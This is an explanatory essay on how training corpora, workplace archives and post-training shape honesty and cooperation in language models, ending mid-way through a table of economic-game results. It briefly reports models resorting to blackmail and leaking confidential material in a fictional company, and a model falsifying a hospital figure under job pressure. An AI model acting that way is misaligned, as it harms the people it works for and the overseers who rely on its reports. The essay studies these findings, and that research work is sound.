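# Whether training data passes human norms of cooperation and honesty to AI models

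## How text can shape what a model does

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people mostly wrote for one another, including sales letters, staff handbooks, court judgments, novels, restaurant reviews and forum threads. Much of this text shows people behaving honestly or dishonestly when money or reputation is at stake. Companies now use these models to answer customers, draft contracts and negotiate prices, so it matters whether the models reproduce that behavior.

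The answer also matters to developers because, if models learn conduct from text, adding text about honest and cooperative behaviour to the training data might make a model behave better. Answering the question requires understanding how a program that predicts text comes to act.

### From a corpus to an assistant

A training corpus is all the text that a developer uses to train a model. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Trillions of times, the model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens before it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this probability as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next in the document would get a slightly higher probability another time. To generate text, the computer picks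 a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

Nothing in this procedure rewards honesty. Training on a letter that conceals a defect makes concealment a little more probable in letters of that kind. Predicting text well also takes more than grammar, because what comes next can depend on what people want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's ending, David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim.

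This first and largest stage is pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so the proportions are public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Midtraining, a shorter stage, then continued the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens of selected documents, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A final 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the models for long documents. The result was a base model, meaning a model before post-training.

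Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually combine three methods. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset, in this case example conversations. Another uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Because this method doesn't need examples to copy, it can strengthen behavior that no document in the corpus demonstrates, if that behavior earns reward.

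*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. That ratio is a poor measure of post-training's influence. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and it deals directly with how the assistant responds, while most of the pretraining corpus has nothing to do with assistants.

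The stages also overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. An Olmo base model therefore already differs somewhat from a plain record of human writing, and a study that treats base models as such a record has to allow for this.

A base model can roughly play an assistant if the text is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, with the model continuing the assistant's lines. The character that a model plays when it answers users is its assistant persona. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model produces when asked to act as a given persona. Post-training starts from this prior.

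### What it means to learn a norm

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes the descriptive norm, which is what most people do in a situation, from the injunctive norm, which is what people think one ought to do. For example, most of the staff at a consultancy might round up the hours they bill clients, even though nearly all of them would agree that they shouldn't. Rounding up is then the descriptive norm, and billing the hours actually worked is the injunctive norm. A corpus that included the firm's chat messages and staff handbook would contain evidence of both.

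Norms about what people do and norms about what people approve of can pull people in opposite directions. Cialdini and colleagues put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage, after either cleaning the floor or covering it in rubbish. In the littered garage, 41% of returning drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one, although the general disapproval of littering was the same in both. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the drivers, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. People followed the norm that the situation made prominent. This is only an analogy for AI models, and whether a prompt can affect a model in the same way is an empirical question.

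For a model, "learning the norm" of honest billing could mean any of four things.

| Sense | What the model does in the billing example |
|---|---|
| Knowing the norm | Answers correctly that padding the hours is wrong |
| Predicting what people do | Estimates correctly how often consultants pad them |
| Acting on the norm as the assistant | Bills the true hours when asked to prepare the invoice |
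| Keeping to it under pressure | Still bills the true hours when the manager says that jobs depend on the quarter's revenue |

Knowledge of norms is the easiest of these to show. According to IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, a chatbot asked whether it is acceptable to lie to a coworker to avoid embarrassment often answers with calm prose about honesty and trust. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. The knowledge is uneven, though. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested predictions about how people react to one another's conduct, and models did worse on what people think should happen (injunctive questions) than on what does happen (descriptive questions). The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.62 and 0.69 for people with close ties, and 0.46 and 0.56 for those with looser ties.

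*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each scenario came with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" When the question was about what is right, the median rate of "yes" was above 90% for every model, and the relationship hardly mattered. The models answered "yes" much less often when predicting what people do, and the rate fell as the relationship got closer. Their answers about themselves were closer to what they called right than to what they expected of people.

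That result is evidence against the simple view that a model does whatever it predicts people would do. The evidence is weak, because "Do you report it?" elicits only a statement of intention, which a model can make without giving anything up.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents a harder test with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office, is entering the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for anything under 30, and the director has said the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. When asked in the third person what Dana should do, the instruct version of Olmo 3 consistently chose to enter 38. In a separate run, it played Dana and had to reply with a single letter, and it chose to enter 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed a screen on the model's own actions, it took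 the option it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than in matched versions without the pressure. The gap between its judgments and actions shrank when it reasoned about the stakes before acting. So the test partly measures the difference between a snap choice and a considered one, since the model gave reasoning with its judgments but not with its actions.

Larger models have also failed under pressure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models controlled email at a fictional company whose plans conflicted with the models' assigned goals. Models from every developer in the test sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material.

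A model's values are dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations. Only the last two rows of the table bear directly on dispositions. A model can score highly on an ethics quiz and still behave in almost any way when it handles invoices.

### Imitation as a mixture of characters

A corpus contains text by both honest people and liars, so knowing that a model imitates its corpus isn't enough to predict whether the model will be honest. In a toy experiment, Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles from a made-up encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single, unnamed author. The network then generated its own articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an author who believed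 one set, 33% with an author who believed the other, and 36% only with an author who believed everything, which is close to the mix in the corpus.

The network also learned to distinguish types of author. A simple statistical readout of its internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. It used the text so far to select which type of author to imitate, instead of drawing on beliefs of its own about the toy world.

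Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the general formula, with hidden "concepts" behind each document, and *PICLe* (2024) restates it for personas. Written for characters c, it is:

P(action | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(action | c, prompt)

The probability that the model does something is a sum over the characters who might be speaking. Each character adds the probability that it is the speaker, multiplied by the probability that such a character would do that thing.

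An invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose that candid sellers account for 80% of the sales texts in a corpus and conceal a known defect 5% of the time. Evasive sellers account for the other 20% and conceal it 90% of the time. If the prompt gives no hint about the seller, the model conceals the defect at this rate:

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.04 + 0.18 = 22%

More than four fifths of that comes from the evasive minority. Now let the prompt mention that the seller offers every buyer an independent inspection, and suppose that this shifts the weights to 95% and 5%:

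0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0475 + 0.045 ≈ 9%

The predicted rate of concealment has more than halved, although the corpus is the same. The odds that the seller is candid rose from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, which only requires the detail about inspections to be about five times as common among candid sellers as among evasive ones. A prompt can just as easily shift the weight toward "evasive". If it shows this same seller already hiding one defect, the weight on "evasive" rises from 20% to 82%, and the predicted chance that the seller hides the next one is about 75% (assuming that each type conceals at a constant rate).

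A developer can also keep the prompt and change the training text. Adding candid sellers until they make up 95% of the corpus gives the same 9% concealment rate on a neutral prompt. Replacing the evasive sellers' texts with ones in which they conceal only 45% of the time gives 13%. Removing evasive sellers altogether gives 5%, because candid sellers sometimes conceal things too, and no choice between the two types can lower the rate further. The rate therefore depends on which characters the corpus contains, how each behaves, and which one the model plays.

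Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, and that post-training is largely a matter of selecting one of them, the assistant, in a lasting way and refining it. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. This would explain why fine-tuning a model to write code with security holes can also lead it to say it wants to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is less likely to be well-meaning in general.

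A model can also learn how to behave from plain description. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. If this generalises from languages to ethics, text about good conduct could change a model's conduct without demonstrations. It is quite uncertain whether it does, because good conduct, unlike answering in German, can be difficult and can lose someone money.

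The formula has limits. Xie and colleagues derive their results for a model that perfectly fits a corpus of documents generated by a simple statistical process. *R$^2$A* (2026), which similarly separates selecting a persona from realising it, presents the split as a description of the model's behaviour that does not require separate parts inside the model. Post-training may also do more than choose a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of this test, the base model typically put the chances near 50–50. The assistant's preferences had affected text written as the user, which a change of character alone would not produce.

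### Three expectations about the evidence

One expectation is that models copy the conduct they read about. This follows most directly from the mixture account, and it predicts that a model trained on more text about evasive sellers will sell more evasively. Its weakness is that it leaves open which characters the model copies. Post-training teaches a model that the assistant is an AI, so the relevant examples might be fictional robots and earlier chatbots, and human salespeople might matter little unless they resemble the assistant in some way.

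Another possibility is that text about conduct mainly changes what a model expects of other people. A model trained on a lot of text about lying suppliers might become a wary buyer without becoming a dishonest seller. In humans, the effects on expectations and on behavior are hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential theory that people prefer to follow a norm if they believe others both follow it and think it ought to be followed. In *Who Doesn't?*, participants who thought corruption was more common were more likely to act corruptly in a game. Some of them may have been justifying their behavior afterward, but the link also appeared when the researchers asked about perceptions before the game.

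Post-training may instead largely decide the outcome, whatever the corpus contains. The best evidence for this in the work above is Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of two assistants built from the same Llama 3.1 base weights. The version with Meta's post-training acted against its own judgment under pressure, but the test did not detect this in Tulu 3, which has the Allen Institute's post-training. Both had identical pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. However, the models are small, and the comparison covers only one pair of post-training recipes. It also didn't vary the corpus, so it doesn't show what a different one would have done. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) also attributes a large effect to the later stages.

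Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to what a model learns in pretraining. Marks and colleagues call the question very poorly understood and cite evidence on both sides. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities that their base versions lacked. Tice and colleagues object to the assumption that pretraining produces a neutral base for later stages to shape, and argue that early tendencies may be difficult to overwrite.

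The three expectations can all be partly true, but they imply different results for a fairly simple experiment. The experiment would train two models on corpora that differ only in how many evasive sellers they contain, then give both models the same post-training. If models copy conduct, the model trained on more evasive sellers should conceal more defects when it sells. If models learn what to expect from others, that model should ask more questions and trust less when it buys. If post-training determines how models behave, the base models may differ, but the finished assistants should behave alike.

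## What written records of business and work contain

In that experiment, the researchers would decide how many evasive sellers each corpus contained, but nobody knows the number for a real corpus. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, and public corpora come with lists of sources but no counts of honest and dishonest dealings. The lists do show which kinds of business record go into a model, and knowing how each kind was produced gives some idea of what it leaves out.

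### Business records in the Pile

The Pile, a corpus from the research group EleutherAI, is small by current standards but well documented. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The Pile* as 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. (One GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes, and a character of plain English is one byte.) At their ratio of tokens to bytes, the corpus contains about 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's pretraining total.

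The table lists the components most likely to contain records of business or work. The last column accounts for repetition, because a training run passes over some sources more than once.

| Component | Contents | Size (GiB) | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | General web pages | 227.12 | 18.11% |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted | 62.77 | 10.01% |
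| FreeLaw | Opinions of US federal and state courts | 51.15 | 6.12% |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers on many subjects | 32.20 | 5.13% |
| Ubuntu IRC | Public chat about the Ubuntu operating system | 5.52 | 0.88% |
| Hacker News | Comments on technology and startups | 3.90 | 0.62% |
| Enron Emails | Internal email of a bankrupt energy company | 0.88 | 0.14% |

Only the Enron set consists of private correspondence between colleagues. Dividing its size by the average message length gives about 520,000 emails. Court opinions take up about 44 times as much of the training text, and the same calculation gives about 3.6 million opinions. Many of them concern crime or divorce, but a model trained on the Pile probably still gets far more text about failed business relationships than correspondence between colleagues.

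Company filings, contracts and news articles have no component of their own. Some of this text appears in the web pages and in court opinions that quote contracts, but the published sizes of those sources aren't broken down by subject. The Stack Exchange network includes a site about working life, but Gao and colleagues give only a total for the whole network. Books and film subtitles, which also portray people at work, make up another 17% of the training text.

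### The trade in workplace messages

Gao and colleagues included the Enron set partly because their other sources contained so little email. AI companies have since started buying email. In August 2026 Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, with a $10 million bid. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that the data includes about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, and says Google is expected to use them to train language models. A court filing in November put the number of emails at 1.9 billion, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Even the lower figure is almost 200 times the number of emails in the Enron set.

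Smaller companies sell their records through intermediaries. SimpleClosure, which winds down failed startups, launched a marketplace for their code in April 2026, with email, Slack messages and documents available in a trial version. In its announcement, SimpleClosure reported nearly 100 participating companies and a success rate of just over 20% for code sales. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which relays a Forbes article, instead reports nearly 100 deals in the past year at $10,000 to $100,000 each. The company's wording suggests fewer completed sales.

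The trade has since grown, and by October the marketplace had handled over 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The founder of one crypto startup got roughly $25,000 for his code and expected about $15,000 more for the company's data in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

Some buyers offer much more. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, says that the AI data company Mercor, which had also bid for Spirit's archive, offered up to $300,000 for the chats, files and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover. Warmly's founder declined. Brokers have emailed other companies about one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), but these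 figures come from sales pitches, and the companies may never receive that much.

Buyers want records that show work from start to finish. 财联社 gives the example of an IT ticket from an employee who can't log in, followed by the engineers' Slack discussion of the cause, an email with the solution and the resulting code change. The Pile contains little of this kind of routine cooperation. The buyers have published nothing about how honest the people in these archives are.

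### Two uses for the same archive

Developers can use an archive of workplace messages in training in two ways. They can add the messages to the corpus, where the model learns to predict them like any other text. Or they can use them to build a simulated workplace, which the industry calls a reinforcement learning gym. There an AI agent is given a task and works through imitation inboxes, calendars and chat channels, earning a reward if it succeeds. Gizmodo gives the example of planning a colleague's birthday celebration.

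SimpleClosure licenses its data for both purposes, and some of its buyers build such environments. Surge AI, another data company, buys archives specifically to build them. Landymore, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, quotes the head of micro1, a similar firm, who thinks that models need the noise of real workplaces to be tested accurately.

Whether an archive is used as training text or to build a simulated workplace matters a great deal for honesty. If the archive contains an email in which a project manager hides a delay from a client, training on that text makes a model slightly more likely to produce concealment. In a simulated workplace, the email might just be something the agent finds while preparing a status report, and the scoring determines which behavior training reinforces. If the score depends only on whether the client renews the contract,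 an agent that hides the delay may do better than one that admits it, even if everyone in the original archive was honest. Checking the report against the project's real status would instead reinforce honesty, even if the archive were full of lies.

An archive therefore influences a model's conduct much less when it is used to build a simulated workplace than when it is used as training text. The effects of rewarding commercial success are a separate question. Little public evidence exists about either use of these archives. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that no company has released tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives. Such tests are lacking for ordinary competence as well as for honesty.

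### What gets written down

Even a complete list of a corpus's sources would be a poor guide to how people behave, because the dealings people write down aren't a random sample. The Enron emails, for example, came to light during the investigation into the company's accounting, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). An honest energy company of the same size would have kept its email private. However, the investigation brought out the contents of the company's servers, not just the incriminating messages, so the set presumably includes a lot of ordinary scheduling and gossip.

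Court opinions are more selective, since a judge writes one only when there is a dispute. A late delivery that two firms sort out over the phone does not appear in FreeLaw. Similarly, journalists report on a supplier who forges safety certificates but not on suppliers who fill theirs in correctly.

Written records can make dishonesty look much more common than it is. In a hypothetical set of a million dealings, suppose 1% are dishonest, and people write up 20% of the dishonest ones but only 0.1% of the honest ones. About two-thirds of the written accounts (2,000 of 2,990) would then describe dishonest dealings.

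Dishonest dealings in the record: 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,000

Honest dealings in the record: 990,000 × 0.001 = 990

Dishonest share of the record: 2,000 ÷ 2,990 ≈ 67%

Suppose 99% of dealings are honest, and people write up 0.1% of the honest ones and 20% of the dishonest ones. About two thirds of the written record would then be about dishonesty. The real odds of dishonesty are 1 to 99, but dishonest dealings are 200 times as likely to be written up, so the odds in the record are 200 to 99, or about 2 to 1. This result depends heavily on how often people write about honest dealings, which is also the hardest number to find out. If they wrote up 1% of these instead of 0.1%, the dishonest share would fall to 17%.

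A model trained on this record wouldn't necessarily cheat two thirds of the time, because a court opinion looks very different from a message to a customer. The model can correctly learn from the opinions that people who appear in them have often cheated someone. The distortion is most harmful where the model has little text from the ordinary situation and has to generalise from the disputes.

The way a document presents misconduct probably matters too. When a judge describes a fraud, explains what was wrong with it and orders the fraudster to pay, the ruling records both how someone behaved and how they should have behaved. An internal email may be written by the person committing the fraud, with no comment on what is wrong. A tally of dishonest dealings would count each document once, but only the email is an example of how to write dishonestly.

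Official documents such as staff handbooks, codes of conduct and annual reports are biased toward good conduct, because they describe how a company wants its staff to behave or how it wants to look to investors. They are decent evidence of injunctive norms (what people are expected to do) but weak evidence of descriptive norms (what people actually do).

Internal archives could correct some of this, because the software saves every message, interesting or not. If it saved honest and dishonest dealings at the same rate, dishonesty would make up 1% of the record in the example, matching its share of all dealings. But some material is removed before the archives reach AI companies. In a September 2026 post on the jobs site Simplify, SimpleClosure's chief executive says that the company excludes sensitive information about employees, pay and health, and that sellers decide what else to include.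 If sellers held back half of the dishonest dealings, the share would drop to about 0.5%, and the record would make business look more honest than it is. People who know they are doing something wrong may also prefer to talk in person.

The sellers aren't typical companies either, since many of them have failed. Landymore asks whether a failed company's practices are the best preparation for succeeding in business. It's also unclear whether failed companies' records show more or less honesty than those of typical companies. A startup running out of money has more reason to mislead its customers, but it could equally have failed because it refused to. Texts from earlier periods are filtered in another way, because only some of them survive.

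### What contracts leave out

Some of what makes people cooperate at work isn't in the documents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economic idea of a complete contract, which would specify what a worker receives for every possible action in every possible circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't check. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

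Their main example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded for each box, with no penalty for breakage, knocks the vase over. The worker behaves differently because the written terms are only part of her agreement. Courts, customs and other people's expectations supply the rest as implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation with other employers, and she would probably feel guilty.

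Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers will never put everything they care about into a reward. They conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can draw on a community's norms to fill the gaps, as the worker does. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of norms, since the right answer changes with the circumstances. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models but describes its specific implications as underexplored.

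A model trained only on contracts would learn a lot about the tasks people agree to do, such as moving boxes, but nothing about the unwritten norms they are expected to follow, such as not breaking a vase on the way. Real training data also includes documents in which people spell out these norms because something went wrong or someone was unsure. Judges have to state implied terms when the parties to a contract disagree about them, and new employees ask strangers on the internet whether they are expected to answer email at weekends. Norms that everybody follows and nobody asks about are probably written down least, and they may matter most for everyday cooperation.

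Written records cover these norms thinly, but models have still learned most of them, judging by how well they answer questions about right and wrong. Getting models to follow the norms is the larger difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish the ability to predict what a community would condemn from a tendency to avoid it, and they expect AI designers to have to build both. A human worker who breaks a norm can lose a job and a reputation. A model can learn about those losses from documents but doesn't suffer them, so even if it knows people would object to a broken vase, it still needs a reason to go around the vase. Post-training might supply that reason, or the model might imitate characters who are careful with other people's property.

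Their argument also applies to simulated workplaces. They cite a car repair shop that rewarded its mechanics for completed repairs, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed fixing, because the shop could easily count repairs but couldn't easily check a diagnosis. The economists sometimes recommend weakening the reward for the easily measured part of the job. An agent rewarded for closing customer complaints is in much the same position as the mechanics.

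### Why counting documents doesn't measure influence

Even someone who counted every dishonest dealing in a corpus wouldn't know how much the documents containing them changed the model. A text that the model could already predict well teaches it little. A rare text might have a large effect on responses to a few prompts and none on the rest, and passages unrelated to business might shape how the assistant treats customers.

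The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it and see what changes. Doing this for each of several billion documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. For a training document z and a test answer q, the estimate is:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the document would respond to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. If the changes that lower the loss on the document also lower it on the answer, the score is high. The matrix H, called the Hessian, corrects for how sharply the overall training loss curves in each direction. It is too big to compute for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

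In principle, influence functions could rank the whole corpus by influence on an answer in which an assistant admits a product's defect, but it is doubtful that the ranking would mean anything. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reports the first systematic check of influence functions for pretraining. The researchers removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, so the researchers could check whether influence functions picked out those sentences.

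On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the others. The top of the ranking, which is what an investigator would read, was less reliable. For one grammatical pattern (sentences such as "There are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were matches. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35% on one corpus and 26% on the other. Many of the remaining sentences were loosely relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

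These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text, and the method may work better on larger ones. Honesty is still likely to be a harder target than grammar. The method works only if researchers can find every sentence with the property and if particular sentences are what teach it. The first condition can't be met for honesty, because no filter can find every sentence that bears on honest dealing. The second was doubtful even for facts. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered the models' accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so the models must have learned most of what they knew in some other way.

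The closest evidence on conduct concerns toxic language. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who ranked training documents by their influence on a small model's toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had confused toxic passages with common function words and with odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead targeted the tokens responsible, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

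Matlin and colleagues also point out that the effect of a group of documents isn't the sum of their individual scores. If a thousand stories about crooked salesmen all teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if removing all of them would change a lot. Measuring their combined effect would require comparing whole corpora, as in the comparison with the evasive sellers.

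## Cooperation and honesty in existing models

Retraining a model on a different corpus is expensive, so most researchers give existing models from several developers the same task and compare the results. If models trained on broadly similar web text still behave very differently, later training is probably the cause. This inference depends on accurate measurements, and most measurements of cooperation come from economic games.

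### How games measure cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version they earn these points:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of 3. A supplier who could send worse goods and a buyer who could pay late are in a similar position.

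When the same players meet repeatedly, they can benefit from cooperating, because defecting may bring retaliation in the next round. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a selfish player who knows when the game ends will defect there. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore has no future benefit either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that selfish players who know when the game ends and understand each other will never cooperate.

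In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, such as $3 out of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports that people offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often choose an even split. They do so partly out of fairness and partly because they fear refusal. The dictator game removes that fear, because the proposer can't lose money through a refusal.

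The money in these games exists only in the prompt, so a model loses nothing real by being generous. Unlike an ethics quiz, a game shows how a model acts, but not whether it would act the same way under real pressure.

### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played 51,906 trials and made 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games about paying into a shared fund, and one each about a shared resource, a restaurant bill and a crowded bar. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, and listed all earlier moves. It labelled the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F, so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the choice.

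GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The human rate is about 37%, but it comes from single-round prisoner's dilemmas, so the comparison is rough. The models differed much less on other measures. For example, their scores for coordinating with another player all fell between 0.62 and 0.85.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for five of the models. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated just after its opponent cooperated or defected.

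| Model | Overall | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

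Round 10, the last, is the most informative because defection there has no later consequences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated almost equally often in round 9. In round 10 Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely, which suggests that it had been cooperating for the sake of later rounds. Opus 4.6 kept cooperating at the same rate, whereas people's cooperation usually falls to between 10% and 20% by the final round. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to these games. Even so, Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated just after an opponent had defected.

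This conditional behavior complicates the headline range, because a model's cooperation rate depends on its opponents. The smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as copying the other player's last move. The nine larger ones, including Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, once per game and strategy. After the first round, 72% of Opus 4.6's choices followed a cooperative move by its opponent, compared with 31% of GPT-5 Nano's. Had Opus 4.6 faced GPT-5 Nano's mix and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about this often:

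0.31 × 92.8% + 0.69 × 4.5% ≈ 32%

That is less than half its actual rate but still about twenty times GPT-5 Nano's. The correction is probably too large, since GPT-5 Nano provoked some of the defections it faced. Comparing only the nine larger models avoids most of the problem, and their rates still range from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5%.

Cooperation also changed a lot between generations from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. A company that replaces its AI purchasing agent with the next version can't assume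 the new one will treat suppliers the same way.

### Models that reason before choosing

One possible cause of such changes is that newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without this step in single-round games, running each game 100 times per model.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away in the dictator game |
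|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

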